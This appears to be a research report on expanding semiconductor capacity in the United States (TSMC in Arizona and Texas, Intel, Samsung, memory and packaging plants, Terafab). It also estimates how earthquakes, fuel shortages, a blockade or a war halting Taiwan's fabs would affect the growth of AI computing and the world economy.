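TSMC is also considering a site in Texas. Wei said on the October call that the company had sent teams there and that American customers kept asking for more capacity in the United States (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). TSMC may also use part of Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas.

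TSMC would spend $22.6 billion on a plant in Brazos County, northwest of Houston, according to an application for tax relief described in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026). The plant would make 2-nanometer or newer chips, starting in 2031. About $14 billion of the total would go to machines and other equipment, mostly in 2030.

TSMC's application in Texas asks for lower school taxes, which the state estimates would save the company $354.1 million, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). The state comptroller supports the application, and the local school district will hold a hearing on December 10 (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*, 2026). TSMC says it is still evaluating the investment.

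The school taxes are a minor part of the decision because they amount to 1.6 percent of the project's cost. The federal tax credit could be worth $7.9 billion if all the spending qualified, but to get it, TSMC would have to start building or spend about $1.1 billion by the end of 2026. That leaves very little time because TSMC has not chosen a site, so the economics of the Texas fab may depend on whether Congress extends the credit.

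Sherman, Texas, is another possible site. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) reports that state documents describe an unnamed company's $45 billion plan for two fabs there. The cost per fab is almost the same as in Brazos County, but this is weak evidence that the company is TSMC, because any advanced fab costs about that much.

A Texas fab would probably be in addition to the $265 billion, which TSMC describes as its Arizona investment. It would not mean that TSMC is leaving Arizona. The Arizona Republic describes further expansion in Arizona as a low priority (Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*), but this can only refer to plants beyond the dozen in the current plan.

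### Subsidies, tariffs or customers

TSMC and the American government explain the expansion differently. The Commerce Department presented the July 2026 investment as a result of the trade agreement signed that January. In the same announcement, Wei thanked the administration but said TSMC was investing to meet demand from leading American customers.

| Announcement | Subsidies | Tariffs | Customers |
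|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, $12 billion | Promises of federal and state support, but no CHIPS Act yet | No threat to chips from Taiwan | Apple and others already bought most of TSMC's newest chips |
| December 2022, $40 billion | Four months after the CHIPS Act | No threat | Apple, AMD and Nvidia attended the ceremony |
| April 2024, $65 billion | Same day as the preliminary grant | No threat | AI demand rising quickly |
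| March 2025, $165 billion | No larger grant | Trump had threatened chip tariffs of 25 percent or more | Wei cited American customers |
| July 2026, $265 billion | No larger grant, but a higher tax credit | Duty-free quota for companies that build | Wei cited American customers |

Subsidies best explain TSMC's early decisions in Arizona. The company added the third fab as part of its grant agreement, and it slowed work on the second while waiting to learn how much money it would get. Subsidies explain the last $200 billion of investment less well, although a 35 percent tax credit on much of that sum is a very large subsidy.

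The tariff threat clearly affected the announcements. Trump said in April 2025 that he had told TSMC it would pay a tax of up to 100 percent if it did not build in the United States. TSMC has twice announced a round $100 billion, without a schedule, at a moment that suited the White House. A company only matching capacity to orders would be more likely to announce specific fabs with dates.

TSMC's construction in Arizona follows demand more closely than its announcements do. Since the AI boom began, it has brought the second fab forward with no addition to its grant, and it is now installing machines there. Wei also made the timing of the latest $100 billion depend on customers' needs, so a fall in AI spending could delay most of it, whatever TSMC has promised Trump.

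Demand explains why TSMC needs more fabs, but not why it builds them in America. The company can sell everything it makes, and Chen describes it as increasingly open about its bargaining power, so customers could hardly force it to build somewhere more expensive. Some customers want American-made chips because they worry about a war over Taiwan, and some because they worry about tariffs, so American policy creates part of the demand Wei cites. Taiwan's shortages of electricity, land and engineers give TSMC another reason to build abroad.

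The most likely explanation is that subsidies brought TSMC to Phoenix, AI demand made it build faster, and the threat of tariffs led it to promise more than it otherwise would have. TSMC's decision on whether to build in Texas could help separate these causes. If it goes ahead there without the federal tax credit and before Washington sets a wider chip tariff, customers' demand for American capacity must be strong enough to pay for a fab largely on its own.

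## Intel, Samsung, memory makers and packaging plants in the United States

Several other companies are building American capacity that could supply AI hardware. Intel and Samsung have fabs for advanced processors, Micron and SK Hynix are building memory plants, and Amkor is building a packaging plant near TSMC's. Elon Musk's companies plan a complex in Texas that would make and package processors and memory. Most of these sites will produce little for AI data centers before 2028. No major designer of data-center accelerators has publicly ordered its main processor dies from any of them.

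### Moving a design to another foundry

Intel could not make Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from the layout Nvidia designed for TSMC. Each foundry has its own rules for the width and spacing of wires, and designers build a chip's layout from that foundry's library of small standard circuits.

Designers can keep the logical description of the chip, which specifies what each part computes. They then generate a new layout with the new library and recheck timing, power use and heat. The circuits that connect the chip to its memory and to other chips are harder to move because they depend closely on how the transistors behave. Designers often license these circuits from specialist companies, which may not yet have a version for the new process.

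Intel's 18A process requires chip designers to change more than most other processes do. Its power wires run beneath the transistors, while those in TSMC's N3 and N2 run above them, so designers have to rethink both the layout and the cooling.

As a rough guide, the new layout takes 6 to 12 months, the masks and first wafers 3 to 5, and testing and corrections 3 to 6. The total is one to two years before volume production, and a serious bug adds several months because the fab has to start again with new masks. Nvidia introduces new accelerators about once a year, so a copy of an existing chip could be out of date by the time it arrived. Designers who use a second foundry therefore usually do so for a future chip.

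Some companies do pay for two versions of the same chip. In 2015 Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 iPhone processor, and Samsung's was about 8 percent smaller. Tesla is doing the same with AI5, its next chip for self-driving cars. Samsung finished designing its version in July (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*), and TSMC is to make the other.

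### Intel's fabs

Intel has mass-produced chips in Arizona since the end of 2025 using 18A, its 2-nanometer-class process. Nearly all are processors that Intel designed itself. On November 18, 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel has not named the customer or disclosed the size of the order, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026).

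The customer will use 18A-P, an improved version of 18A that entered risk production in June. In risk production, a foundry makes small batches to prove that a process works. Stan (2026) points out in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel has not explained how the new deal differs.

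The order may not be for an accelerator. Unconfirmed reports link Apple to 18A-P for Mac processors. The analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by 张, says Amazon, Microsoft and Google are struggling to get enough capacity from TSMC for their CPUs, the general-purpose processors in servers. AI data centers also need CPUs, so an order for them would help, but it would not increase the supply of accelerators.

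Tan also said that 18A yield was now 70 percent, without specifying how Intel measured it. If the figure is for dies of about 100 mm², roughly the size of a laptop processor, the simple yield model used earlier gives an 800 mm² accelerator die about a 6 percent chance (0.7⁸) of having no defects, because it covers eight times the area. Designers could salvage many of the flawed dies, but 18A would still be a poor choice for an accelerator with dies that large. If the figure is for a much larger die, 18A has far fewer defects per unit area.

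Intel is also short of capacity. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, reports that Intel's two 18A sites produce up to 15,000 wafers a month. If that is the combined total, it comes to 180,000 wafers a year, or about 5 percent of the world's advanced supply in 2025, and Intel needs most of them for its own products. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, writes that the company canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel is now equipping Fab 62, another Arizona fab. Intel's Ohio site won't open until 2030 or later.

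Intel's next process, 14A, is the better prospect for accelerators. In 2025 Intel warned that it might abandon 14A if no major customer wanted it, but by July 2026 it had committed to mass production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Intel's finance chief says defects are falling faster than at any time since the company's 22-nanometer process of 2011 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*).

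TechSpot lists eight companies that are reportedly evaluating 14A, including the four largest accelerator designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. This is weak evidence of future orders, because an evaluation costs little and gives the buyer something to mention when it negotiates with TSMC. A company that committed to 14A in early 2027 could probably have chips in volume in late 2028 or 2029.

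Intel will be a real second source for accelerators once a named company orders main processor dies from it in volume, with a delivery date. An order for 5,000 wafers a month would be large enough to matter, because at yields like those assumed for TSMC it would supply dies for about 1.5 million Blackwell-sized accelerators a year. The US government's stake in Intel gives officials a reason to press companies to place such orders, so a prepayment or a repeat order would be more convincing than a first announcement.

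### Intel's packaging

Intel may be able to help sooner with packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS, a thin layer of wiring lies under all the dies. Intel's method, EMIB, instead uses small silicon bridges in the package's base, only where two dies meet. This takes much less silicon and makes very large packages easier to build, but the connections between dies are generally less dense. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico and can package dies made by TSMC.

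Microsoft is the first company to announce that it will use EMIB for chips of its own design. Intel (2026) announced the agreement on the same day as the 18A-P customer, but the two deals are separate, according to 박 (2026) in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*. Microsoft designs both accelerators and CPUs, and the companies haven't disclosed which chip will use EMIB or when.

Moving only the packaging is easier than moving the die, but the designer still has to rearrange the die's connections and test how heat affects the package. After that, Intel's lines could relieve the shortage of CoWoS. TSMC would also benefit, because more packaging from competitors would help it sell more wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Intel's packaging could therefore increase the supply of accelerators without reducing the world's dependence on TSMC's fabs.

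### Samsung in Taylor

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, near Austin, is closer than Intel's to making AI chips in volume for an outside customer. Samsung announced it in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but slowed the project because it had too few orders. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of its AI6 chips from Samsung through 2033, and Samsung is now preparing the fab for 2-nanometer production.

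Reports differ on whether Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, has started production. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, reported in September that it had. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* puts the start of trial operations in December, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*, from December 4, puts full-scale production in early 2027. The September production was probably test wafers. Going from trial runs to full production within a few months would be very fast for a new process in a new building, so large volumes seem more likely in the second half of 2027.

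Yield is the main uncertainty. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that yield will determine both the delivery of Tesla's AI5 and whether Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, orders 2-nanometer chips.

Tesla's order averages about $2.4 billion a year over 2027–2033, which would buy roughly 10,000 wafers a month at an assumed price of $20,000 each. Musk has called the contract's value a minimum. Tesla intends these chips mainly for cars and robots and may use some to train AI models, so they will add little to the supply of accelerators for everyone else.

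Samsung has assigned all the planned capacity of the first Taylor fab, according to EconoTimes. It is discussing 2-nanometer orders with AMD, but it would probably have to make those chips in South Korea or wait for its second Taylor fab, where it plans trial production in 2029 and mass production in 2030. Farooqui (2026) reports in *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory* that, according to the town's mayor, the foundations were largely finished by August. Samsung could therefore open the second fab sooner if it had orders to justify buying the machines.

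Texas gave Samsung $250 million in 2025, in addition to its federal grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor*, 2025). The federal grant covers fabs in Taylor but no advanced packaging plant, so a customer that ordered accelerator dies from Taylor would need to have them packaged by another company or at Samsung's plants in Asia.

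### Memory

An accelerator with an American-made processor die still needs HBM, and the supply of HBM has limited accelerator output since 2025. HBM makers thin memory dies, drill tiny holes in them for copper connections, and stack them on a base die that controls the stack. Nvidia's B300 has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks of 12 memory dies each, for a total of 96 memory dies.

The memory for a B300 takes more wafers than its processor dies do. The dies-per-wafer formula gives about 520 memory dies of 11 by 11 millimeters on a wafer. If 80 percent end up in working stacks, one wafer provides the memory for a little over four B300s, while one wafer of processor dies is enough for about 25. At those rates, 5,000 wafers of Blackwell processors a month would require nearly 29,000 wafers of memory.

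Micron is the only company building American fabs that could make the memory dies for HBM. In December 2025 it brought forward the first wafers from its new fab in Boise, Idaho, to mid-2027, and said a second fab there should be operating by the end of 2028. In January 2026 it broke ground on the first of up to four fabs near Syracuse, New York, which should start supplying memory around 2030. These fabs will make ordinary memory as well as HBM dies.

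Micron also plans to stack HBM in the United States, probably after the second Idaho fab is running. Until then, it would have to send its US-made memory dies to Asia for stacking and bring them back for packaging.

SK Hynix's $3.87 billion plant beside Purdue University in West Lafayette, Indiana, will stack and package high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the second half of 2028, but the memory dies will come from South Korea. SK Hynix also buys the base dies for its newest HBM from TSMC, so HBM packaged in Indiana would still depend on fabs in South Korea and Taiwan. Samsung makes its own base dies on a 4-nanometer process but has no HBM plant in the United States.

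### Amkor's packaging plant

Amkor broke ground on its packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona, on the edge of Phoenix, in October 2025. It plans to spend $7 billion in two phases, finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. The plant may therefore open before TSMC's packaging plants in Arizona.

Apple has agreed to be the first and largest customer of Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona. TSMC signed an agreement in 2024 to buy packaging and testing services there, including CoWoS. Nvidia said in 2025 that it was working with Amkor on packaging in Arizona. None of the three customers has published how many chips it will have packaged there. Apple's phone processors use a simpler kind of packaging than AI accelerators do, so how much the plant adds to AI supply will depend largely on how much of its capacity Apple uses.

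If every company keeps to its schedule, an accelerator with a processor die made and packaged in the United States and HBM stacked in Indiana could be on sale by early 2029. One that also has American-made memory dies would probably come later. Even then, most of the package's base materials and many of the smaller parts in a server would still come from Japan and Taiwan. The first such accelerators would be a small fraction of what American data centers buy.

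### Terafab

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026, a project to make chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots and for the AI data centers SpaceX wants to put in space. The site in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, would hold processor fabs, memory fabs and advanced packaging under one roof, according to FOX 4's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (2026).

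SpaceX has a strong reason to want its own chip supply. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Musk told investors Nvidia would give SpaceX only a very small share of its GPUs in 2027. SpaceX can also afford the first phase of Terafab, which should cost $16.8 billion, since it spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

But $16.8 billion is less than the nearly $22 billion cost of one TSMC fab in Arizona, and Terafab is supposed to include memory and packaging too. The first phase must therefore be either a small factory or the beginning of a larger one. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, puts the initial buildout at $55 billion and all phases at more than $119 billion. The announced 100 million square feet is about 2,300 acres, slightly more than TSMC's land in Phoenix, so it is probably the area of the site and not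 the factory floor.

So far, the project's progress has mostly been approvals. The county's commissioners voted 4–1 for a tax abatement in June (Texas Border Business' *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*). Two school districts then supported tax breaks worth an estimated $1.66 billion. In August the state added a $30 million grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Graves (2026), in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*, reported on December 3 that SpaceX had filed construction permits. The timing may be related to the federal tax credit, which requires construction to begin by the end of the year and could be worth up to $5.9 billion on the first phase.

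SpaceX has never made advanced processors, so the hardest part for it is the manufacturing process, which money and land won't provide. Intel joined the project in April, and Tan said in October that the two would keep working together. Musk's team also asked Samsung for help. Samsung has since turned down Musk's proposals on memory and new facilities, according to an investor EconoTimes cites.

TSMC confirmed on its October earnings call that it was in talks too. Wei left open who would own a shared plant but said that it "must be run by TSMC". Musk had written earlier that month that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it. By November, Musk was reportedly willing to let TSMC build and operate the plant (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*), but neither company has announced a deal.

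The dispute is partly about access to manufacturing know-how. Musk wants to start with standard machines, modify them to work faster, and build custom ones wherever production is held up. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) reports that chipmakers worry a customer so closely involved would learn their methods and become a competitor, although Wei did not give this as a reason. If TSMC ran the plant, Terafab would be much more likely to work, but it would be another TSMC site and not an independent source of chips.

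*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), a weak source, gives a target of 2027 for test chips and a date of 2028 for the project. Those dates are hard to believe, because TSMC needed 43 months for its first Phoenix fab even with a working process to copy. At that pace, Terafab would reach volume production in mid-2030. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects it to take five to ten years, which seems more realistic unless TSMC takes over.

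### American capacity outside TSMC

The dates are company targets unless the table describes them as likely.

| Site | Product | Process | First volume output | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Arizona (current fab) | Intel's processors | 18A | End of 2025 | CPUs for AI servers, no announced accelerator |
| Intel, Arizona (Fab 62) | Processors, possibly for outside customers | Probably 18A or 14A | Likely 2027–2028 | Depends on outside orders |
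| Intel, Ohio | Processors | Not settled | 2030 or later | None this decade |
| Intel, New Mexico | Advanced packaging | EMIB and other methods | Already running | Could ease the CoWoS shortage soonest |
| Samsung, Taylor (first fab) | Tesla's AI chips | 2 nm | 2027 | Mostly cars and robots |
| Samsung, Taylor (second fab) | Processors | Probably 2 nm or newer | 2030 | Possible second source for accelerators |
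| Micron, Idaho (first fab) | Memory dies | Advanced DRAM | First wafers mid-2027, volume likely 2028 | Dies for HBM, at first stacked abroad |
| Micron, Idaho (second fab) | Memory dies | Advanced DRAM | Around the end of 2028 | More dies for HBM, possibly stacked in America |
| Micron, New York | Memory dies | Advanced DRAM | Around 2030 | Large long-term supply |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM | Stacking and packaging | Second half of 2028 | Direct, but with Korean memory dies |
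| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | CoWoS and others | Early 2028 | Could package dies from Phoenix |
| Terafab, Texas | Processors, memory and packaging | Not settled | 2028 target, likely 2030s | Mainly for SpaceX and Tesla |

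## What would happen to AI computing if Taiwan's output stopped

A stoppage of a few days at Taiwan's fabs would hardly affect AI computing, but a stoppage of a year would end nearly all its growth. The chips already in data centers would keep running. Four kinds of event could stop the fabs, and they differ greatly in how long they would last and how much damage they would do.

| Event | How long fabs might stop | Damage to the fabs | Share of a year's output lost |
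|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake like those of 2024 and 2025 | Hours to days | Scrapped wafers, machines out of adjustment | Well under 1% |
| Power or fuel shortage | Days to weeks | Scrapped wafers | Up to 10–15% |
| Blockade or quarantine | Weeks to many months | Little at first | A quarter to nearly all |
| War | Years | Fabs destroyed, or intact but cut off | Nearly all, for several years |

The shares are rough estimates based on the cases below.

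### Earthquakes

The April 2024 earthquake cost TSMC about NT$3 billion ($93 million) after insurance, according to its annual report. It lowered the quarter's gross margin by half a percentage point but did not damage the EUV machines or cut the power, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake*, whose headline confuses Taiwan dollars with Korean won. The fabs were running again within a day (Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider®*).

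A weaker earthquake in January 2025 did more harm because it struck Chiayi, close to TSMC's fabs in Tainan. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but had to scrap some unfinished wafers, losing NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), a little over half a day's revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cites a press report of up to 20,000 affected wafers, less than half a day of the company's total output. Production was back to normal within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

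A stronger earthquake could do much more damage. After the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, the chipmaker Renesas needed almost three months to restart its fab in Naka and about six to restore normal supply. TSMC's main sites stretch from Hsinchu in the north to Kaohsiung in the south, so a single earthquake is unlikely to shut all of them for that long.

### Shortages of power, fuel and helium

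A fab's machines can't run on reduced power. Even a short power cut can ruin wafers in the middle of a step, and engineers must then clean and readjust the machines. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to Samsung's Austin fab for a few days, and the fab took about six weeks to return to nearly normal output.

Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy. In early 2026 gas supplied 50.6 percent of its electricity, coal 31.2 percent and renewables 15.4 percent, according to SETN. Taiwan had five months of oil in storage but only 11 days of gas. Gas is hard to store because it arrives as a liquid at about −160°C and needs insulated tanks. At the rate of use in a model described below, Taiwan needs almost one gas tanker a day.

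The war with Iran tested these supplies in 2026 by disrupting the Strait of Hormuz, the route for Qatar's gas exports. Qatar also extracts helium from this gas. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks because it carries heat well and is inert. The war cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

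Taiwan was vulnerable because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China then restricted its own helium exports on July 10 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). By mid-July the United States had become the main supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

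Later that month the fighting spread to the Red Sea. Taiwan brought forward its winter oil and gas planning, although supply on the island remained stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). TSMC's profit still rose 69 percent in the third quarter, so the shortage cannot have reduced its production much.

Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July that a disruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. The economics ministry dismissed the concern and said the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The events of 2026 support the ministry's view as long as Taiwan can buy fuel and gases elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence that the supply chain would withstand a blockade, because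 ships from any supplier might not arrive.

### How a blockade would reach the fabs

In a quarantine, a government inspects or intercepts ships on a limited scale and presents this as law enforcement. A blockade is an act of war under international law. The distinction matters more to diplomats and insurers than to chipmakers, because shipping companies might stay away in either case.

China's coast guard is already practicing part of this, though its patrols have not stopped Taiwan's trade. Global Times' *China Coast Guard conducts routine law-enforcement patrols* (2026) reports a coast guard statement that its ships had patrolled and verified vessels east of Taiwan since June. After another patrol on July 31, Taipei condemned the operation as an attempt to expand Beijing's control (gCaptain's *China Coast Guard Patrols Waters East of Taiwan, Angering Taipei* (2026)).

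In a blockade, electricity would probably fail first. Once the natural gas ran out, Taiwan would lose about half its power. TSMC used 9 percent of the island's electricity in 2023, which would be 18 percent of what remained. The government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting off other industries and rationing power to homes.

Materials would run short more slowly. Fabs keep stocks of chemicals and blank wafers, but many of the purest come from Japan, and the light-sensitive coating used in lithography lasts only months in storage. The machines also need parts and specialists from ASML and other foreign suppliers. A fab could work around one broken machine, but its output would fall as more failed.

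If flights continued, parts and engineers could still arrive and chips could leave. The world's 3.8 million advanced wafers made in 2025 weighed about 475 tonnes before packaging, enough to fill about four large cargo planes. But planes can't carry liquefied gas, so fuel would be the problem. FlightGlobal reports that a general airlift would need nearly all the US military's long-range transport capacity and still would not be a long-term solution.

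### What the war games found

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the most detailed public study of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It ran 26 war games set in 2028. In 21 of them, rules fixed how far each side could escalate, from Chinese coast guard crews boarding ships to a wider war with American strikes on the mainland. In the other five, players decided how far to escalate. Most games covered 20 weeks, and models estimated how many ships got through each week and how much electricity Taiwan could produce with their cargo.

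Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted 7 weeks and oil lasted 20. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), if no shipments got through, electricity fell to 20 percent of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. TSMC alone would need almost half of that electricity, so chip production would almost certainly have stopped by then.

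Results were better when the United States escorted convoys. In one game, electricity fell to 35 percent and returned to normal by the twentieth week, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. When the United States sent munitions but no forces, Chinese submarines and mines sank 40 percent of the ships bound for Taiwan. Two of the five free games ended in general war, so a blockade might soon escalate.

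The model treats electricity as one national supply and does not simulate a fab. It also assumes that Taiwan's last nuclear plant is still running. The plant has since closed, so Taiwan would start with about 6 percent less generating capacity than the model assumes. China might allow its own trade with Taiwan to continue. Cancian estimates that Taiwanese manufacturing would fall about 20 percent if that trade alone stopped.

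In summer 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, and a Taiwanese university center simulated a slower kind of pressure. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes the exercise, in which five teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and other partners. The China team asked Qatar to delay gas deliveries, spread rumors of blackouts, hacked grid controls and sent its coast guard to patrol around the island. The American team thought it could redirect gas cargoes within one to three days, but wanted Taiwanese investment in return.

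FDD concludes that Taiwan's leaders would eventually have to choose whether to send power to homes and hospitals or to fabs. The exercise relied on its players' judgment rather than the shipping and combat models that CSIS used, so it is better evidence of how governments might behave than of how long the fabs would keep running.

Taiwan held an energy-crisis war game and live drill in July 2026, and a main concern was a gas reserve of at least 11 days, according to TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026).

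A short blockade would interrupt chip output for longer than the blockade itself lasted. If the fabs stopped for two months and lost all their unfinished wafers, they might need six weeks to restart and another three months to finish the first new wafers. The world would then lose about six months of output.

### War

War could destroy the fabs or leave them intact but unable to operate. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could take control of the company by force, because its fabs depended on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

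Cancian writes that building comparable fabs elsewhere could take a decade. A single fab takes two to four years, but the machine makers could not equip dozens at once. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, and TSMC owns well over a hundred. Most of the engineers who know how to run the newest processes are in Taiwan, and some might not be able to leave.

### What would happen to the stock of computing power

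Suppose the world's AI computing power would normally grow by a factor of g in a year. For every unit in operation at the start, new chips add g − 1 units. If a disruption removes a share s of the new chips, the stock grows by a factor of

1 + (1 − s)(g − 1).

With g = 2.5 and s = 0.9, the stock would grow by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.15, which is an increase of 15 percent instead of 150 percent.

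Recent data suggest an even sharper drop in supply. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Huawei, whose chips do not depend on TSMC, had about 3 percent of sales in late 2025. The dies TSMC makes in the United States still go to Taiwan for packaging, so a full stop in Taiwan's output could remove about 97 percent of new supply.

| Case | g | s | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
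| Normal year | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Two-month stop, about six months of output lost | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nine tenths of new supply lost for a year | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| All but Huawei's chips lost for a year | 2.6 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

In the last case, the world would end the year with 40 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If the stoppage lasted a second year and Huawei's output stayed flat, the figure would be about 16 percent.

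The formula leaves out the retirement of old chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years. If every chip lasted four years and the stock had always grown 2.6-fold each year, retirements would remove about 4 percent of it in the first year of a disruption and 9 percent in the second. The stock would then start to shrink. In practice, owners would keep old chips running longer because they could not replace them.

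Inventories would reduce the impact in the first few months. At the end of 2025, buyers had 4 million H100-equivalents that they had not switched on. Accelerators typically ship about eight weeks after packaging, so some would already be outside Taiwan. Better software would also let companies do more with the chips they had.

The effect on each user would depend on how the available chips were allocated. Most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI, so they could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could double its share even if no new chips were made. This would become harder as the leading companies' share rose, and Epoch AI expects that share could be much larger within a few years.

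### How much American plants could replace

TSMC planned for its first fab in Phoenix to make 240,000 wafers a year. If TSMC used all of them for Nvidia's Blackwell, leaving none for Apple or AMD, it could make the dies for about 6 million accelerators, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. That would be more than 40 percent of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that companies should sell worldwide in 2026 if sales follow the recent trend.

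The United States has no CoWoS plant to package the Nvidia dies made in Phoenix, and Nvidia would have to adapt its design before Intel could package them in New Mexico. The Phoenix fab might also lose the chemicals and engineers it gets from Taiwan. American plants could therefore replace almost none of the lost accelerators in the first months, despite having enough wafers for a large share of them.

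The table gives rough estimates for a stop that begins at each date, assuming that South Korea still supplies memory.

| Date | Processor wafers | Packaging | Memory | Lost accelerators replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 240,000 a year | No CoWoS, some capacity at Intel | No American HBM | 0–2% |
| 2028 | 600,000 a year | First lines at Amkor, perhaps TSMC | Stacking in Indiana from late 2028 | 5–10% |
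| Early 2030s | Perhaps a fifth to 30% of the newest capacity | Several plants | Dies from Idaho and New York | 15–25% |

The estimate for 2028 depends mostly on packaging. If American lines could handle 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month and the world's capacity had reached 150,000, the American share would be about 7 percent. Neither Amkor nor TSMC has published a figure for Arizona, so the share could easily be half or double that. By the early 2030s, it could plausibly reach a fifth if the companies build most of what they have announced. If American lines replaced a fifth of the lost output and g = 2.5, the world's stock would grow by about a third in a year instead of 5 percent.

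Memory could limit AI chip production if a war also interrupted shipments from South Korea. Micron's American fabs would then have to supply almost all the HBM, and they will not make much before 2029. Even if South Korea kept shipping, SK Hynix would lose the base dies it buys from TSMC for its newest HBM. Older HBM does not need those dies, so Nvidia could keep Blackwell in production more easily than its newer Rubin.

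Samsung and Intel could help only with chip designs that customers had already adapted to the two companies' manufacturing processes. Adapting a design after a blockade began would take one to two years, and the blockade might be over by then.

### Estimates of the economic loss

| Study | Scenario | Loss in one year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade without lethal force | $2 trillion | About 2% |
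| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade and American sanctions | $5 trillion | About 4% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War with American involvement | $10 trillion | About 10% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War with American involvement | $10.6 trillion | 9.6% |

The Rhodium Group, a research firm, added up the trade and production that a blockade would put at risk. The total could overstate lost GDP, since companies might find other business. But Cancian notes that Rhodium called its figure a floor because it left out many indirect effects.

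Bloomberg's 2024 study combined several models of trade, chip supply and financial markets. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reports that industries that use chips directly produce 5.6 percent of the world's economic output, or nearly $6 trillion. Bloomberg assumed that output of advanced electronics would fall 60 percent in a blockade and 85 percent in a war, which would also disrupt South Korean production (The Columbian). A 60 percent fall across all these industries would cost about $3.6 trillion, so at least a quarter of Bloomberg's $5 trillion estimate for a blockade must come from other effects, such as lost trade and falling markets.

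Bloomberg assumed that production would fall in proportion to the supply of chips. Companies with inventories or substitutes might lose less output than this implies, while a carmaker missing one cheap chip might have to stop production entirely. Cancian adds that most macroeconomic models are designed for changes in demand and are poorly suited to interruptions in supply.

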